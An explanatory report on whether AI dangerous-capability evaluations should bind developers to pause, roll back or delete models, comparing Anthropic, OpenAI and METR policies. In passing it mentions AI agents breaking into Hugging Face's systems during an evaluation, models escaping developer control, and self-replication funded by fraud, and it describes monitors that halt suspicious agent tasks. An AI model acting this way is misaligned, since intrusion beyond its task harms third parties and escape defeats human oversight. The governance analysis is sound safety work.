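# Should dangerous-capability evaluation results automatically trigger shutdown, rollback or deletion?

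## Evaluations, thresholds and the responses they could trigger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, regardless of whether it is inclined to. Developers of the most capable models run these tests during training and before release. They look mainly for the ability to help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, to break into well-defended computers, or to automate the research that produces more capable AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

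Someone has to decide what a test result means for the model. The dispute is over whether to decide beforehand, by setting a rule that applies once the result arrives, or afterwards, treating the result as one piece of evidence among several.

### What the tests measure

In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described the ideal experiment for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Researchers would recruit capable people without deep expertise, give them basic equipment and the model, and tell them to make and release a particular weapon. A control group would have search engines and textbooks but no model. Nobody can run this experiment, so testers approximate it. They can have novices practise the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert play a future model in a chat window, to learn where advice helps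 most, and then turn the transcripts into questions for real models. When the primer appeared, testers most often just asked models questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI's questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong.

Cyberattack capability is easier to score because an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) either works or does not. The ExploitBench benchmark measures whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100 percent on it in 2026, but the company worried that the training data had contained the answers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), staff then built a second version from 20 more recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and operating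 system.

Automated AI research is the hardest of these abilities to test for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists two open benchmarks, RE-Bench and MLE-bench, which give AI agents machine-learning engineering tasks. The abilities that worry developers are broader than any such task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one threshold at the point where a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. One of OpenAI's measures relies on an observed result rather than a test: whether a model has produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company could sustain for several months. The acceleration would already be under way when this measure was met, and OpenAI calls the measure a "lagging indicator".

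### From a score to a finding

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in advance by a developer, at which the developer's policy calls for a response. Most thresholds are written in words and most test results are numbers, so people have to judge whether a result meets the threshold. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, which is not the same as reaching any particular score.

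OpenAI's automated tests, for example, have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached the actual capability threshold. Staff report the scores, and how far to trust them, to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior employees. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. It considers both the scores and what OpenAI's framework calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's leadership can then approve or reject the group's recommendations.

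Some companies have relied more on simple numeric thresholds. Magic, a developer of coding models, promised to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models passed 50 percent on a public programming benchmark. Elon Musk's company xAI made release depend on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That figure is easy to check, but it measures how reliably the model refuses to answer rather than how much it knows.

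Testers often cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, because most evaluations are easier than the real task they stand in for. A model that answers biology questions worse than a person working without AI would probably be little help to someone making a weapon, but one that answers them very well may or may not be. As models improve, easy tests therefore stop providing reassurance well before they can show that a model is dangerous. Poor results are also limited evidence of safety, since a model that fails today may succeed with better prompts, further training or more tools. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, and according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, ruling out a capability completely will probably never be possible. Good results can mislead too, when a model has memorised tasks like the ones in the test. For Astra, the uncertainty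 lasted a few weeks. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company wrote that it could not rule out the highest, "Critical", level of hacking ability, and by 1 September it had concluded that the model met it.

One way to allow for the uncertainty is to set the warning threshold below the level of real concern. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to test its models each time their "effective compute" grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in technique.) It aimed to make the tests trigger about a factor of six in effective compute before a model reached the ability that worried it. A model that scored just under the threshold at one check would therefore have at most four times the compute by the next,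 still short of six. The drawback is that a trigger tied to such a test will, by design, fire on models that are not yet dangerous.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, with development or release delayed until they are. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise, to a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help. It would also have to make it very unlikely that terrorists would steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. A developer that could not manage this should not release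 the model, or even store it.

METR, then named ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy built on it on 19 September of that year. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the matching safety standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Amazon, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai agreed to set their own thresholds. They also agreed to "not develop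 or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risk below those thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, of which nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Legislators had also taken up the idea by then. California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, and OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with that law and the European Union's code of practice.

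The policies included in this count prescribe quite different responses. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, wrote that work on a model "must be paused" if it cannot secure the weights to the necessary level. The chipmaker NVIDIA mentions only mechanisms to pause development "when necessary", without specifying who decides what is necessary. The policies also change over time. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's at version 3.1, and Anthropic has since dropped its original commitment to pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI's framework was under revision too.

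### The possible responses

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model crossing an evaluation threshold could lead to several responses. If the right protections for its weights already existed, staff would activate them and continue training. If not, they would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the danger level, they would immediately lock down access to the weights, and the chief executive, the head of information security and others would meet to decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale proved more capable than testing had suggested, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risk.

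Version 2.2, which METR quotes, went further on paper. If no interim measure would do, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold, or delete the weights if the problem was their security. This made withdrawal or deletion part of the rule, though only as a last resort, whereas the 2023 text had left the decision to a meeting.

| Response | What it stops | Can the developer undo it? |
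|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards: measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as filters on its output, monitoring and protection of its weights | Some dangerous uses, or theft, while the model stays in service | Yes |
| Withheld release | Use by outsiders; staff can still use the model and train it further | Yes, by releasing it later |
| Paused training | Further growth in the model's abilities; the existing version remains, and so does the risk of theft | Yes, though the lost time does not come back |
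| Shutdown: stopping a model that is already running or in use | All use of that model, harmless use included | Yes, while the weights exist |
| Rollback: replacing a model with an earlier version | Use of the newer model's extra abilities; customers keep a service | Yes, if the developer keeps the newer weights |
| Deletion: destroying every copy of a model's weights | All future use of the model, and theft of it | No; the developer would have to train a new model |

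"Pause" on its own means a temporary halt to training, testing or release that keeps the model intact so that the developer can still study it. Deletion is the only response in the table that rules out further study. It works only while the developer controls every copy. Once the developer has published the weights or someone has stolen them, nothing the developer does to its own copy affects the others.

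### What "automatic" means, and what sets it off

An "automatic" response can mean two different things. A company can fix its response in advance and leave people to carry it out. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level works this way, since an employee still has to stop the training run. Software can also act by itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra, which was over the Critical threshold but had added safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop a suspicious task without waiting for a person to intervene. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers whose own software calls the model, the task ends.

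In the debate over evaluation results, "automatic" refers far more to rules fixed in advance than to responses carried out by machines. Serious evaluations take a long time and their results need interpreting, so responding within milliseconds would gain little. A binding trigger is a rule under which a stated result leads to a stated response without a fresh decision on whether to respond. Decision-makers must consider an advisory result, but may decide that other factors outweigh it. The distinction is less clear in practice. Under OpenAI's framework, people use their judgement to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, so even a fixed response would depend on that judgement.

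Developers also stop because of actual incidents, not just test results that show what a model could do. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it halted certain frontier training for two weeks. Because the break-in prompted the pause, rather than an evaluation score, this is weak evidence that a company would stop on a test result alone, without any damage.

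An alarm from live monitoring concerns only what a model appears to be doing at one moment, and it normally stops a task and leaves the model in service. False alarms are more acceptable here than under a rule for halting development, because a user who loses a task can usually start again. OpenAI, for example, expects its monitors to interrupt some legitimate work with Astra.

There are three positions on how to act on evaluation results. Supporters of binding triggers hold that a developer should decide in advance which results count as dangerous and how to respond, then carry out that response whenever such a result occurs. Others would treat results as advice, because they think tests are too uncertain and circumstances too varied to choose a response before seeing the case. A third group would make only a pause automatic. During the pause, people would review the evidence and decide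 whether to resume, add safeguards, roll the model back or delete it.

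## The case for binding automatic triggers

The case for binding triggers begins with if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop and then defended in two 2024 papers. The Carnegie Endowment primer, published in September, describes how the commitments work in general. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), published in December, suggests which capabilities should trigger them.

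### What the Carnegie papers propose

Karnofsky calls the capability in an if-then commitment a "tripwire", and he sketched six. A model could coach a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon, or raise a moderately funded state weapons programme to the level of a team of top experts. It could do the same for a state's hackers, greatly speed up the discovery of serious software flaws, make professional persuasion far cheaper, or automate AI research. To qualify, a capability had to carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, even after society had begun to react. Large-scale fraud might not qualify, because banks would invest in detection after the first incidents.

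The protections also had to be difficult to put in place. If a protection is quick and cheap, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk seems plausible, without a conditional commitment. Conditional commitments are for measures that are expensive or need long preparation, such as making a model reliably refuse to help with weapons, or protecting its weights from thieves with inside help. Applying these measures to every model would hold back useful products. If they are tied to a capability, the developer bears the full burden only when that capability is near, so people who disagree about how soon that will be can accept the same rule. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away expects to pay for little beyond testing.

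Karnofsky describes tripwires as educated guesses, and he expects judgment calls about likelihood and acceptable risk to play a large part in any commitment. To make results easier to interpret, he proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. As a precedent, he cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear bomb without classified information.

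A model that passed a limit eval might still be unable to cause harm in the real world, but testers would have no harder test to run. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model can cause such harm, and act accordingly. Taken literally, the primer's rule against even storing a model that the developer cannot secure would require deleting the weights.

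### Deciding before the launch date

A rule made in advance can lead to a better outcome than good judgment exercised later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed this for government policy. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but if houses were there, the government would do best to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government then pays for the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best when a government announces it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

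An AI lab with a launch date can get into the same position. Suppose it plans to launch a model in September, and its product teams decide in January whether to spend $20 million on safeguards. The lab's leaders estimate that launching without safeguards would cause $150 million of expected harm and that missing the date would cost $200 million, so if the safeguards aren't ready in September, they will launch anyway. The teams can work this out in January and have other things to do, so they skip the safeguards, and the lab causes $150 million of expected harm that $20 million would have prevented. If the leaders had no power to launch without safeguards, the teams would build them and the model would launch on time.

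In Kydland and Prescott's notation, the September decision is π₂ and the teams' January decision is x₁. Leaders who choose π₂ in September take x₁ as given. Leaders who commit in January also count the effect of π₂ on x₁, multiplied by the value of that change. The two choices agree only if this product is zero, meaning that either expectations about September didn't affect the teams' January decision or the effect didn't matter.

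Everyone in this example thinks long-term, and the leaders care about the harm. Real launches add cruder pressures, such as waiting customers and rivals with similar models. *Stop AI Now*, an essay by an advocate of halting development, raises the concern that chief executives may be unable to pause at the critical moment even when they recognise that a model is dangerous.

If the teams fail to finish the safeguards despite the rule, the lab must wait and lose $200 million, which is $50 million more than launching would have cost. It can't make an exception without teaching its staff to expect another. Announcing the rule is also not enough. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of their Nobel prize, points out that the public will not believe a government that is free to go back on its plan.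 A company that writes its own policy can rewrite it, so the argument is much stronger for a rule that someone else enforces than for a voluntary promise. In his primer, Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation.

Time inconsistency does not always call for a fixed rule, either. According to the Academy, the central bank reforms of the 1990s grew out of Kydland and Prescott's research. Those reforms largely made the banks independent of governments, which left room for judgment but gave the decision to people who did not face elections.

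### Less room for motivated reasoning

People who want to launch a model can usually find reasons to think launching is safe. After a worrying result, they can ask whether the test was too strict, whether half-finished safeguards will do, or whether a rival is about to release a model with the same ability anyway. These are reasonable questions, but people under a deadline are likely to settle them in favour of launching. If developers adopt a binding rule before testing, they settle these questions before they know which answers would let them launch.

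An automatic trigger needs a precise rule to work. In his second paper, Karnofsky quotes thresholds from company policies, including OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", and warns that such wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation once easy tests stop being informative. His limit evals are meant to specify the level of ability in question.

Even when a rule specifies the response precisely, someone must still decide whether the model has crossed the line. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and came to oppose rigid commitments by a single company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalled "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because the opposite finding would have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but his account suggests that a developer bound to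 a response may be tempted to skew the finding instead. A developer that is serious about the rule would therefore have to let outsiders scrutinise the finding as well.

### Rules that outsiders can check

When a policy specifies the response to a result, an outsider can check compliance by knowing only the result and what the developer did. If the result is advisory, the outsider has to reconstruct the whole decision, often without the company's evidence. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early case for these policies, therefore includes accountability among the parts of a good policy, meaning that outsiders should be able to verify that the company is keeping its commitments and that the company should not change them in a rushed or opaque way. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a research institute's critique of Anthropic's first policy, also lists verifiable thresholds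 among its top recommendations.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano valued Anthropic's policy for tying concrete actions to concrete thresholds, which gave the public something definite to debate. But he noted that nobody had yet worked out the audits that would give outsiders confidence in the company's security, and that the company could change the policy by publishing a new version with its board's approval. He would have preferred independent oversight.

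Publishing evaluation results does not help much if no expert examines them. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, warned in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025) that a company could publish detailed evaluations that nobody outside the company reads. He distinguished between exploring what a model can do and giving it increasingly hard tasks until it fails. Only the second supports a claim that the model is below a threshold, and he thought company reports could easily blur the difference.

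### Work on safeguards before they are needed

A company that has promised to hold back a model until safeguards are ready has a reason to start building them early. Painter, whose team advises companies on these policies, has seen this happen. Leaders who have made no such promise tend to see the teams that build models as vital to the company, and safety and security as nice but unrelated. Once they commit, they realise that unfinished security work could delay the next model, and they hire more people to do it.

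Karnofsky (2026) believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons without something like the company's policy. Researchers prioritized "Constitutional Classifiers", filters that block such help, largely because of the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to run the filters cheaply in live products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners selling access to the models had to run the same filters.

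The effect on information security was more mixed. The company worked hard to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes weights harder to steal, but Karnofsky worries that it neglected duller improvements. The next level of the policy seemed to require protecting weights from state-backed thieves, possibly within two years. He saw no plausible way to do this without something close to a pause, and the sense of urgency disappeared. He concluded that commitments work best when the target is ambitious but achievable.

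Karnofsky has a stake in the matter because he is married to Anthropic's president, as he disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023). His evidence only partly supports binding triggers. He credits most of the policy's effect to a public goal that leaders clearly backed, and he thinks the embarrassment of missing such a goal is a strong incentive on its own, though weaker than the prospect of having to stop training.

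### Why extreme security is hard to promise

Painter's talk was about security strong enough to keep a foreign government from stealing a model's weights. Experts disagree about whether any company could achieve this, or for how long. Cost is another obstacle, especially for small companies. Some frontier developers had fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that meeting the requirements might mean halting research and moving the entire team to security.

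Deciding when the requirement applies is becoming harder too. Developers have mostly argued that their models are safe because they are not capable enough to be dangerous. METR tried to test the limits of this argument with AI research tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. By early 2025, models did about as well as people in their first two hours. Painter expected even tasks of this length to become too easy soon. He suggested that some triggers might have to rely on how much a company uses a model in its own research, or on reports of incidents.

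METR's 2023 proposal included an escape clause for a company that believed its rivals' models already posed an unacceptable risk and that had tried every other way to prevent that risk. The company could continue, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe. Painter thought developers would quite likely feel pressure to break their own limits in this way. He hoped they would admit it openly, so that governments could impose the limits on everyone. But an escape clause weakens a binding trigger, because the developer decides whether to invoke the clause when it most wants to continue.

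### Will an early rule fit later models?

A rule written years ahead may describe the wrong danger. Some early policies referred to a model's ability to spread across the internet and pay for its own computing, for instance through fraud. Painter later came to see automated AI research as the more important turning point. Karnofsky warned in his primer that many of the tests and protections of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two.

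Supporters reply that developers can build in safety margins and revise the rules on a schedule. With a margin like Anthropic's factor of six, a trigger set somewhat too high can still fire in time. Developers also don't have to write every rule at the start. Anthropic's first policy required the company to define the next safety level, and the tests for it, before training models beyond the current level. Some protections are useful even when the prediction is wrong. For example, securing a model's weights makes them harder to steal, whatever the thief plans to do with them.

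A company that revises its policy on a fixed date, before it tests the next model, can correct mistakes without knowing which wording would let that model through. A revision made after a model has crossed the threshold is hard to tell apart from an override.

### Will the trigger fire too late?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants an outright pause, objected in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023) that developers keep building stronger systems by default, and that even the most careful ones give only vague conditions for stopping. He called this "a clear recipe for disaster". He wanted to reverse the default, so that developers would need a reason to continue. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds that preparations can't wait until a superintelligence is already trying to kill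 people.

A trigger could come too late in several ways. A model might escape its developer's control during training or testing, before anyone could act on a result. Its abilities might jump from below the threshold to far above it between two tests. Or other developers might be so close behind that they reach the same level soon after the first developer stops.

Christiano thought Anthropic's first threshold had a "well over 90%" chance of triggering before an irreversible catastrophe, and that very good policies could cut the overall risk perhaps tenfold. He agreed that a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce the risk further, but thought governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. A pause in the West alone might push development into countries with laxer rules, and progress could speed up once it ended because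 chipmakers would have kept producing hardware. Waiting for a trigger also gives researchers stronger models to study. Christiano conceded that a tenfold reduction could still leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably object to calling a 1 percent chance of extinction "responsible".

His estimate was a judgment about one threshold, and later events are broadly consistent with it. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the protections for that threshold because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. These protections came early, possibly much earlier than necessary.

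This is less reassuring for automated AI research, where progress could speed up sharply once a model reached the threshold. METR recognised in its 2023 proposal that adequate protection might then depend on major advances in basic safety science, and that a policy might have to commit the developer to an indefinite pause. Even if the trigger fired in time, the developer would have to stay paused until those advances were made, while any competitor without the same rule carried on.

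## The case for treating evaluation results as advice

Competition is central to the case for treating evaluation results as advice. Its supporters think the right response depends on facts that nobody knows when writing the rule, such as how strong the evidence is, which safeguards exist by then and what other developers are doing. They want someone to weigh those facts when the result arrives and be accountable for the decision. Anthropic has made this case most fully. After more than two years with a pause rule, it replaced the rule in February 2026 with published goals and regular risk reports.

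### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it planned to add safeguards to its models when they reached a threshold, and hoped the test results would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. But it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Once its models passed the quick biology tests, it could neither rule out the danger nor demonstrate it. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. The company therefore had little evidence to persuade anyone else.

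Anthropic had also expected government help by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but governments moved more slowly than it had hoped, and policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The old policy's higher levels called for safeguards that one company probably cannot build. The research organisation RAND has described a security level, SL5, that could stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

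Under the old rule, Anthropic might have had to pause alone and indefinitely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains why the company thinks this could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

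Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He expects that a lone pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He also compares the situation to a race in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but they depend on the politics and evidence at the time, and he doubts he could define them in advance.

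Any developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can use this argument to justify continuing, so all of them could continue. The argument also applies only to binding one company alone. Anthropic itself thinks it would be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

### Rules that turn out wrong

Fixed rules can misdirect a company's work even if it has no rivals. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that abilities at that level did not require the next set of safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to further testing and faster preparation. If a model had crossed the threshold before then, the rule would have required expensive safeguards for little benefit.

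Anthropic also found that testing every three months made staff spend time running evaluations that they could have spent improving them, so it lengthened the interval to six months. It dropped its fixed sixfold safety margin because its testers could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. This weakens the reply that a margin can make up for a badly placed trigger.

Karnofsky has seen that when the people carrying out a rule think it unreasonable, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. He therefore wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He thinks a rigid commitment makes it harder to make bad decisions if its writers predicted the future well, but harder to make good ones if they didn't. However, Anthropic changed the checkpoint, the testing interval and the margin while it still had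 a pause rule, so these cases are better evidence for revising rules than for abandoning them.

### Published goals and Risk Reports

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It thinks the industry should meet a much stricter standard, under which a developer makes a strong argument that even a well-funded group could not get such help from the model or steal its weights. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers don't.

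Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its progress in public. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one just because it cannot achieve it. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways past its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do this. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished on 6 October.

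Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report. It covers all public models and those internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. In each report Anthropic has to describe what the models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe and which safeguards are in place. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. If the risk from the industry as a whole is high and Anthropic continues partly because its own contribution is small, it has to admit this, compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to seek regulation.

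Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help choose its directors, can also request a review.

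Anthropic still promises to delay development and release as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures. Karnofsky expects these promises to do little good or harm, since a company rarely knows how capable or safe its rivals' unreleased models are.

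He expects more from the reports, because staff can be honest about danger when admitting it no longer forces the company to stop. The second report, in August 2026, gives this some support. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, reports that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

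But Anthropic had also changed its threshold for new weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic thinks its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new definition. It presented the change as a way to track the danger better, which may be right. But even with the pause removed, a company could still redefine a threshold as its models approach it.

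### The Centre for the Governance of AI's assessment

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post that gives their own views, compares three choices Anthropic had. The company could keep its promise and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the promise but use the policy's escape clause, which would give it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the promise and add other measures, which they think was the best choice.

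They particularly value the Risk Reports. A model can be dangerous before its release, and no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They also prefer the Roadmap's specific goals to the old policy's higher safety levels, which Anthropic had never fully defined. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any better ones that a competitor adopted at comparable cost.

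Williams and Freund mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have led others to act. If Anthropic instead reported high risk and defended the release anyway, it would attract less attention. Other developers might also copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest some promises it could have made without much difficulty, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

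Their verdict is favourable partly because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. Anyone who thinks outsiders could have held the company to its old rule will see the rule's removal as a greater loss.

### OpenAI's advisory group and its rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a halt at the Critical level and relies on advice for almost everything else. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough for release. It aims to make any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

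The group has little independence from the person it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a release by delaying its advice. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The framework's "marginal risk" clause also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It can then lower its own requirements in that area only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

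The reasoning is that withholding an ability does less good once people can get it elsewhere. For example, if criminals can already use one model to write a certain kind of attack, a second model with the same skill may add little danger. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless, and a company needs few safeguards to stay ahead of a rival that has almost none. If several companies reason this way, each can relax its standards because the others have relaxed theirs.

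### Should a risk estimate decide?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn of the same danger when companies include competitors' expected behaviour in their risk estimates. The paper is mainly about risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. Other industries use such limits. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

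A developer could use a risk threshold to set its capability thresholds. It would decide how much extra risk of, say, a biological attack is acceptable, map the ways a model could contribute to one, and work out how capable a model could become before the risk passed the limit. But there are few past incidents from which to estimate the risk. Suppose a company will accept an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. If one expert estimates an increase of 1 in 100,000 and another 1 in 1,000, a strict rule would approve or block the model depending on which expert the company asked.

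Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates become more reliable. This gives only limited support to treating evaluation results as advice, because they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which they describe as a key trigger for safety measures, including pauses. They considered capability evaluation results "significantly less uncertain" than risk estimates. Anthropic's later difficulty with ambiguous thresholds makes that difference look smaller, and Koessler and colleagues allow that capability thresholds, too, might only inform a decision.

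### Who would say no?

The people who decide on a release often have a large stake in it. *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The Center is not a neutral source, since it had organised a public statement against the company the day before, but with sums this large, a long delay could cost shareholders a great deal.

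A critic in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that even the old pause rule had depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, since they could change the rule. Karnofsky does not expect such a policy to make any leading company unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. He relies on smaller pressures. Leaders dislike missing public goals, and a good report from one company makes another's poor report look worse. These pressures could plausibly get a company to build a filter on time, but they are weak reasons to give up a major release.

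Boards have real power over whether a company proceeds, but directors are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and they depend on its executives for much of what they know. OpenAI's directors can overturn a release decision. Anthropic's board and Trust must approve a Risk Report if the argument for continuing depends heavily on what rivals are doing, but in other cases they learn of the decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it.

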